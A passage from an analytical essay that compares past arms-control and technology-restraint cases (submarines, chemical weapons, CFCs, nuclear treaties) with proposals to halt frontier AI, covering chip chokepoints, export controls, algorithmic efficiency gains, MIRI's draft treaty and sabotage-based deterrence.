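- how clearly the rule separates what it permits from what it forbids
- whether armed forces can obey it in practice
- whether each side can tell if the others are obeying
- how many countries have to take part

Restraint on submarine warfare failed on the second point. A rule agreed between the world wars required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine has no room for a second crew, and it loses its main protection when it surfaces. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule.

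Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked. This probably confuses cause and effect, because governments tend to accept complete bans on weapons they hardly need. Such bans would look effective even if the wording made no difference. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused because they wanted submarines.

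They also think that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has restricted exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons, while governments have broken many binding treaties in wartime. Past agreements can make new ones easier, as the landmine treaty probably did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. But countries can also reverse this progress. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 and the landmine treaty nine months later.

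### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse to let foreign inspectors look wherever they like because inspectors learn more than whether a government is cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because governments could address that fear by allowing such inspections.

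Suppose we measure monitoring by the chance that it detects a secret weapons programme in a given period. If spies and satellites cannot provide enough monitoring by themselves, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when:

minimum monitoring that deters cheating ≤ maximum monitoring that is safe for the inspected country

Above the safe maximum, the other side would gain more by using what it had learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, cheating does not pay in their model if

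[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *d* is the chance of detection, *p* is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in that period, and *k* is its cost. *G* is how much better off the country would be with the new weapon than if it were punished for cheating, and *S* is how much better off it would be under the agreement than if it were punished. Suppose *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1. If *p* is 10 per cent, monitors need a 33 per cent chance of catching the programme. If *p* is 20 per cent, they need an 88 per cent chance. A country that could safely accept monitoring with up to a 50 per cent chance of detection could therefore make an agreement about the slower programme but not about the faster one.

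Iraq is their most detailed example. By 1996 it had suspended its work on banned weapons, although Saddam Hussein meant to resume once sanctions ended. American intelligence had failed to see how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got before the 1991 Gulf War, and it could not confirm the suspension from outside. Inspectors needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam, and to search his palaces, where they could learn things that would help someone kill him. Saddam had reason to fear this, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at these sensitive places, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

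Coe and Vaynman's theory explains Iraq's obstruction of inspections better than it explains the 2003 war. They are too confident that full inspections would have prevented the war if inspections had not endangered Saddam. Inspectors returned in November 2002, made about 700 visits, entered presidential palaces and found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded.

It also explains fairly well what governments limited between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. Limits on aircraft would have been harder to check, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors for land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how badly its supplies had run down, and France might then have stopped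 believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s American officials demanded access to Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles used narrower inspections. American experts devised a sensor for use at a missile factory, which could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Neutral inspectors who report only whether a country is complying could also help, but Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust them.

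Most evidence on inspections comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members later abandoned.

### Civilian twins

Almost every military technology has a civilian relative, so this alone cannot explain why governments control some and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. They examined 24 technologies, some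 of which changed over time, giving 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 episodes, including warships. Many agreements, with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

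Space technology entered the bottom right-hand corner, the "dead zone", in the 1970s, when satellites were being used for many purposes and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and neither side found a way to check the other's intentions without exposing its most sensitive satellites.

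The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union violated on a vast scale. Trager would explain the convention by the low value governments place on biological weapons, a factor that Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave out. Their result is suggestive at best, because some of the groups contain very few episodes and Vaynman and Volpe did the sorting themselves. Still, it fits what negotiators said at the time.

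A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military had moved its missiles into silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two governments soon agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, and both changes probably helped. A more drastic solution is to ban the civilian version as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that between the wars a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to monitor than a limit on military ones, but countries would have had to give up cars and lorries.

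### Six conditions compared

The table below rates sixteen cases as they stood when restraint began, and notes large changes afterwards. "Value" means what holders expected to gain, and "visible" means outsiders could detect a violation. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Value | Capable actors | Visible | Chokepoint | Good substitute | Clear line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
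| CFCs, 1987 | High | Few producers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held, with one large breach |
| Supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Moderate | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held 52 years |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Several | Only in use | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Human cloning | Low | Many | No | No | Yes | Yes | Held so far |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Low | Many | No | No | Yes | Yes | One breach, then held |
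| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Moderate | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held among members |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate | Many | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low, except to Moscow | Many | No | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly held, with one vast breach |
| Battleships, 1922 | High | Five | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held about 14 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | High | Dozens | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly held |
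| German reactors, 2011 | High | One government | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held so far |
| Landmines, 1997 | Low, later high near Russia | Many | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Failed near Russia |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | Dozens of laboratories | No | No | No | Yes | Held seven months, as planned |
| Encryption exports | Low, then high | Few, then many | No | No | No | Yes | Held about 40 years, then failed |
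| Gas shells, 1899 | High in war | Several | Yes | No | No | No | Failed in 1915 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High | Two | No | Yes | No | Yes | Never agreed |

The availability of a good substitute best distinguishes the cases where restraint held from those where it failed. Restraint at least mostly held in all eight cases where there was a good substitute, even when outsiders could hardly detect a violation. There was no good substitute in the three clearest failures (encryption, gas shells and the Baruch Plan). A technology's value matters for much the same reason, because a useful technology is easier to give up when something else does nearly the same job.

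When a technology was valuable and had only poor substitutes, lasting restraint needed physical obstacles. Battleships and nuclear weapons both required large industrial plants that few countries had or that suppliers could control, and outsiders could see at least some of the work. The Baruch Plan shows that a chokepoint and a small number of countries are not enough if neither side trusts the other or can see what it is doing. Having a clear limit did little to determine which restraints lasted, since nearly all of them had one. The loophole in the 1899 declaration weakened that ban, but the encryption controls failed despite a perfectly clear limit on key length.

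The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is an exception to this pattern. The experiments were valuable and hard to detect, and they had no substitute, but nobody is known to have cheated. The researchers were giving up only a few months' work, and most of them knew each other or depended on the same funders. Heritable editing is an exception in the other direction, because restraint failed even though most scientists saw little reason to edit an embryo. One man did it because he thought it would make him famous.

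The table omits three conditions: whether anyone else gains when a country stops, fear of retaliation, and political change. When Germany closed its reactors, coal was a costly and deadly replacement, but no rival could use its own reactors to conquer Germany. Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. On political change, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a new leader or domestic unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement, with strict inspections if they had previously expected to be deceived. The 1987 missile treaty, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, seems to fit this argument.

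The table has only sixteen cases and six overlapping conditions, so several other explanations would fit it about as well. It is also easy to rate a technology's value as low because people gave it up. The best protection against this is evidence from before the outcome, such as American officials' doubts, before the biological weapons treaty existed, that germs were much use as weapons, or the million tonnes of CFCs that customers were buying each year.

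Even an accurate rating can go out of date, as encryption's did once people began shopping and banking online. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, when it thought it could defend its border with Russia without mines, and left in January 2026.

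## How far AI meets these conditions

AI changes faster than any technology in that comparison, so its ratings can go out of date within months. The table below rates frontier AI on the same six conditions as of December 2026.

| Condition | Frontier AI | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Very high, both civil and military | Hinders |
| Capable actors | Three companies lead, with others months behind | Helps for now |
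| Visible | Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its chips are doing | Mixed |
| Chokepoint | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Helps for now |
| Good substitute | Existing models for many customers, nothing for a government that fears a rival | Mixed |
| Clear line | Training compute can be counted, but it is a poor measure of danger | Mixed |

The biggest obstacle is demand for the technology. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at more than $65 billion, based on its August sales. Armed forces also want AI. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

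In earlier cases, the best sign that restraint would last was a good substitute for the restricted technology. AI has a partial substitute, because today's models could keep running if development of more powerful ones stopped, and many customers might hardly notice the halt for a year or two. But today's models would not be enough for a government that expects the next model to decide a war.

Few companies would have to stop. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Google's best model was close behind. Those three companies are fewer than the five naval powers that agreed to limit battleships in 1922, though the companies just behind them would have to stop too.

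### Chips and the machines that make them

Each step in making an AI chip depends on a handful of suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) | All of them, 44 machines in 2024 |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70 per cent in mid-2025, and more of the most advanced chips |
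| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, with about 60 per cent from SK Hynix in mid-2025 |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | About 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026 |

The If Anyone Builds It website relies on this concentration in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* It argues that governments could close some enormous data centres and stop production of the best chips, and most people would not notice. It adds that this is already harder than it would have been in 2020 or 2023, because companies are building more chip factories.

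A halt would have to control what people do with existing chips for as long as they keep working, because cutting off the supply of new chips would not remove them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that at the start of 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the leading chip of 2023. Completing a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, or about 0.2 per cent of that stock. (This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum.)

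China is also trying to do without the foreign suppliers. Its factories make AI chips with older ASML machines, though the chips are slower than Nvidia's best. In early 2025 engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but by the end of that year it had not produced a working chip. If China succeeds, the Netherlands and the United States could cut off the supply only in agreement with Beijing.

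### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with several changes of direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a licensing system for the whole world, called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

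- Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will give a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- The government formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model.

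BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, calls the products "super intelligence (SI) chips" in its announcement. The phrase refers to AI chips in general, since the US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

The first change closes a legal gap that Chinese companies had used to rent the best chips in other countries when they could not buy them. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

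Smuggling is another gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and other equipment. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) notes that the American government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. The inquiry is part of a wider search for foreign companies that diverted chips to China. The article also describes a split in the Trump administration over how many chips to sell abroad.

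These controls test the chokepoint but don't attempt a halt, because they leave American companies free to train whatever they like. The results are mixed. A million smuggled chips would be a serious failure for a treaty that aimed to stop all large training runs. But Chinese developers are clearly short of chips, since they rent them abroad and pay smugglers for them. A worldwide agreement would also remove one cause of the smuggling, because China would have promised to stop its own companies instead of helping them get around an American rule.

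### Open weights and distillation

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the gap depends on what is measured.

- Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap at about four months.
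- On cybersecurity it is six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Perhaps three to seven months after a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, anyone can download a similar model. After that, a halt can only prevent further improvement. Governments have done little to stop developers from publishing model weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. The export category that the November rule abolished never covered published models, so keeping it would not have helped.

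An AI model is as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP was, but a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware to run, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. Making the model much more capable takes even more hardware. The hardware chokepoint therefore still matters after a model is published, though less each year.

Distillation is another way for followers to keep up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer needs only one or more accounts with the company that runs the stronger model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation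 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation weakens a policy of staying ahead much more than it weakens a worldwide halt. Each new American model gives followers something better to copy, so a company racing to keep its lead also helps its rivals advance. If the leaders stopped, followers would have nothing stronger to copy and would have to make further progress themselves.

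### How a compute limit decays

Many proposals for a halt would forbid training runs above a certain size. Runs are easier to count than ideas, and the large ones need buildings that satellites can see. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of about six each year according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs *C*/*r*^*t*. For a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, this gives:

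| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

A data centre of 40 megawatts is hard to hide. One of 0.2 megawatts uses about as much electricity as a supermarket.

A fixed limit, such as the one in the November export rule, weakens as the same capability takes less computation to reach. The rule applies above 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting just under that amount would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. If the estimate of Ho and colleagues holds, two years from now the same number of chips could reach the same capability in about three and a half months.

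Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power the same money buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with a sixfold annual gain in algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year. The paper uses a lower estimate for algorithms, about threefold a year, but still concludes that monitors would have to watch more and more computing power over time or a great deal of it from the start. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because a first bomb takes about as much uranium now as it did in 1970.

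Training a frontier model may already take less computing power than most plans assume. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to report only training runs above that size. The next day, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" in *backslashN's Shortform* for agreements that rely on counting compute. The example given was Plan A, the proposed American and Chinese slowdown, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to use them.

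Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Fable 5.0, one of its strongest models, and that this year's better methods could produce an equally capable model with 10^26. If he is right, a limit of 10^26 operations would cover the next generation of the largest models but would soon miss new models as capable as today's.

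### Whether a halt would slow the algorithms too

The sixfold figure is much less certain than the arithmetic built on it. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability score, *S*, from its results on many tests, and assumed that

*S* = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much the score rises with extra compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. The average *k* was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family share a training method and differ mainly in size. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

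The result depends heavily on *k*. With Llama 2 alone the answer is four, with Llama 3.1 alone it is twenty, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one (no improvement at all) to fifty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that found between two and six. The differences matter a great deal for a treaty. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and governments cap every run at 10^25:

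| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after three years | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

No such trend can continue indefinitely. Ten years of sixfold annual gains would reduce a requirement of 10^26 operations to what a single H100 can do in about 70 minutes, and hardly anyone expects that. But a cap set at a tenth of today's requirement would fail after only a year or two of such gains.

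All these estimates come from years in which developers' computing power kept growing, and a halt would change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Researchers find better algorithms by testing them, and they need large experiments because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Kaplan thinks algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

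Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the scale of training. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main inventions of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of compute. By contrast, Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, and say that they lacked the data to check. If Gundlach's team is right, developers confined to small runs would make much slower progress than sixfold a year.

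Scarce chips will matter less, however, if AI systems, which already do part of the research, can replace experiments with better reasoning. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that this has not happened yet. It estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but raises the overall pace of progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, partly because experiments still need computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research staff can make up for a lack of computing power. One version of their model implied that staff can do so easily, but another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they hardly can.

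A halt would probably slow efficiency gains, but how much depends on what it covers. A cap on the size of each training run would leave a company free to use the same chips for thousands of smaller experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute used for capabilities research instead. In its example, a company that now uses 66 per cent of its compute for this research would cut that to 20 per cent and use about half of its compute to serve customers. This would directly slow the search for better algorithms, but it would not affect algorithms already published or researchers who need only a few hundred chips.

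### Halting one capability

Governments would find a halt much easier to accept if it covered only the dangerous things AI can do. They would have to define those things by testing finished models, because measures taken during training are a poor guide. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Companies use different data and test settings, so the comparisons are rough, but a rule based on loss would have missed much of the difference in capability.

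The three capabilities that worry people most overlap with useful skills to different degrees.

| Capability | Overlap with useful skills | What else a user needs | What a developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Partial | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | Certain training texts and answers on a few topics |
| Cyberattack | Nearly complete | A computer and a target | Access for people it has not checked |
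| Automated AI research | Nearly complete | Large numbers of advanced chips | The chips |

Dangerous capabilities are easiest to separate from useful ones in **biology**, where developers can test for them fairly directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial that compares how often novices succeed at simulating the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. The knowledge is also specialised enough to leave out of training. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models did about as well as before on other subjects and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, and a much more capable model might work out what it had never read. Leaving the material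 out would also make models less useful to medical researchers, because vaccine designers need to know how viruses spread and evade the immune system. A person with a dangerous recipe still has to make the germ, so governments can also control laboratories and companies that sell DNA.

**Cyberattack** is much harder to separate from programming. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses with general models. But in Barry's figures, open-weight models lag further behind on cybersecurity than on most other tests, which suggests that the skill is not just a by-product of general ability. This is probably because the leading companies train their models heavily on long programming tasks, which is also what their customers pay for. A developer can refuse requests that look like attacks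 or give its strongest model only to known defenders. These measures restrict use, the stage at which a halt is easiest to reverse, and they don't affect an open-weight model released a few months later.

**Automated AI research** draws on programming, mathematics and experimental design, so a developer could hardly remove the skill without removing most of what makes a model valuable. Kaplan wants to prevent what he calls recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. Restricting how people use the skill is more realistic than preventing models from acquiring it. Frontier research takes place in a few companies and requires many chips, and a company could forbid its models to work on their successors, much as many countries let scientists clone human embryos but not implant them. General progress would continue at the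 speed of human researchers. The rule is meant to slow progress, but the slower pace would also tempt competitors to break it.

Outsiders would find it hard to check such a rule today. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute. The evaluation group METR has already had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

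## Treaties to ban or limit advanced AI

Some proposals would ban AI systems beyond a certain size or ability. Others would let companies build such systems with an international agency's approval. Under a third approach, which needs no treaty, governments would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to dominance. A treaty would have to give inspectors from rival governments access even to places whose owners did not want them there, whereas METR could examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave permission.

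### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles and compares each with older treaties.

| Articles | Subject | Main rule |
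|---|---|---|
| I–II | Purpose | Nobody develops superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
| III | Government | An American and Chinese council, in which each has a veto, oversees a technical body |
| IV | Training | Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal, and those above 10^22 need approval |
| V | Existing chips | Owners register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site |
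| VI | New chips | Inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre |
| VII | Use of chips | Inspectors continuously check what registered clusters are doing |
| VIII–IX | Research | No work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| X | Information | Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, up to 20 surprise inspections per country a year |
| XI–XII | Enforcement | Five days to answer a complaint, then sanctions, sabotage or force |
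| XIII–XIV | Revision | Tests of permitted models and a conference every three years |
| XV | Leaving | Twelve months' notice, and the country gives up its large clusters |

The limits on chips make the limits on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculations, they need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could train small models but would struggle to reach the banned size.

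The developer of a run between the two limits would have to hand over its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, wherever it took place. A Brazilian university with a few dozen chips might therefore need permission from both the United States and China. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

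The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. Existing models could stay in service, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because a fixed limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve.

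That weakening is also why they would restrict research, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. They cite American laws on nuclear secrets and secret patents as precedents. But the NSA failed to control cryptography research, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can treat a privately discovered fact as secret from the start.

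The ban would last until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). That could take decades.

The draft's rule for inspecting suspicious sites is a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to monitor each other's countries independently, which they would presumably do anyway.

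The book's website also has a version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law".

### An agency like the IAEA

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. A few weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea. Companies would declare large projects to the agency, and its inspectors would audit them, test the models and set rules on security and release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a treaty of this kind. Auditors would examine models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, as well as the developer's information security and decision-making.

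Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for AI licensing. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and check whether any is missing, whereas an agency that licensed AI would have to judge whether a new model was safe, which no existing test can establish. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for this reason, since regulators know no better than companies how to align a superintelligence. An agency could more easily check compliance with a numerical limit, which is roughly what the technical body they propose would do. It would still need someone else to punish violations. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

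### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published a different scheme. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project and then quietly disrupt it. If that failed, it could attack the data centres and their power supply, first by cyberattack and eventually with missiles. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

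But nuclear retaliation can come after an attack, because submarines would survive it, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must know how close the rival is, and a government that was unsure might strike too early or too late. The saboteur must also destroy something the project cannot quickly replace, which is difficult if the advance comes from a better algorithm or if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

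The threat also works only if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities. This would require much of the communication and monitoring that a treaty needs. Deterrence also might not halt AI, because two rivals moving at the same speed could tolerate each other's progress until both had developed dangerous AI.

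### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with counting AI chips. Chipmakers and server companies already have sales records showing who bought most of the world's AI chips, but governments have no shared register. Owners would also have to report every cluster above the limit. Sales records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

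Inspectors would then compare the count with what they could see. With cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so it needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise such a site as another large user of electricity, so the draft would send inspectors into aluminium smelters. Intelligence agencies can already do this kind of search, and probably know where the largest data centres are. Such searches work much less well for clusters of 1,000 chips and hardly at all for clusters of 100.

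| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When governments would register it | What would help foreign inspectors most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, watching the black market |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, informants |
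| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informants |

The draft sets conflicting deadlines for registering the smallest clusters. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer deadline is more plausible, and small clusters matter less at first because training on them takes so long.

Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member and could not easily sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a separate party, but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

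### Checking what the chips do

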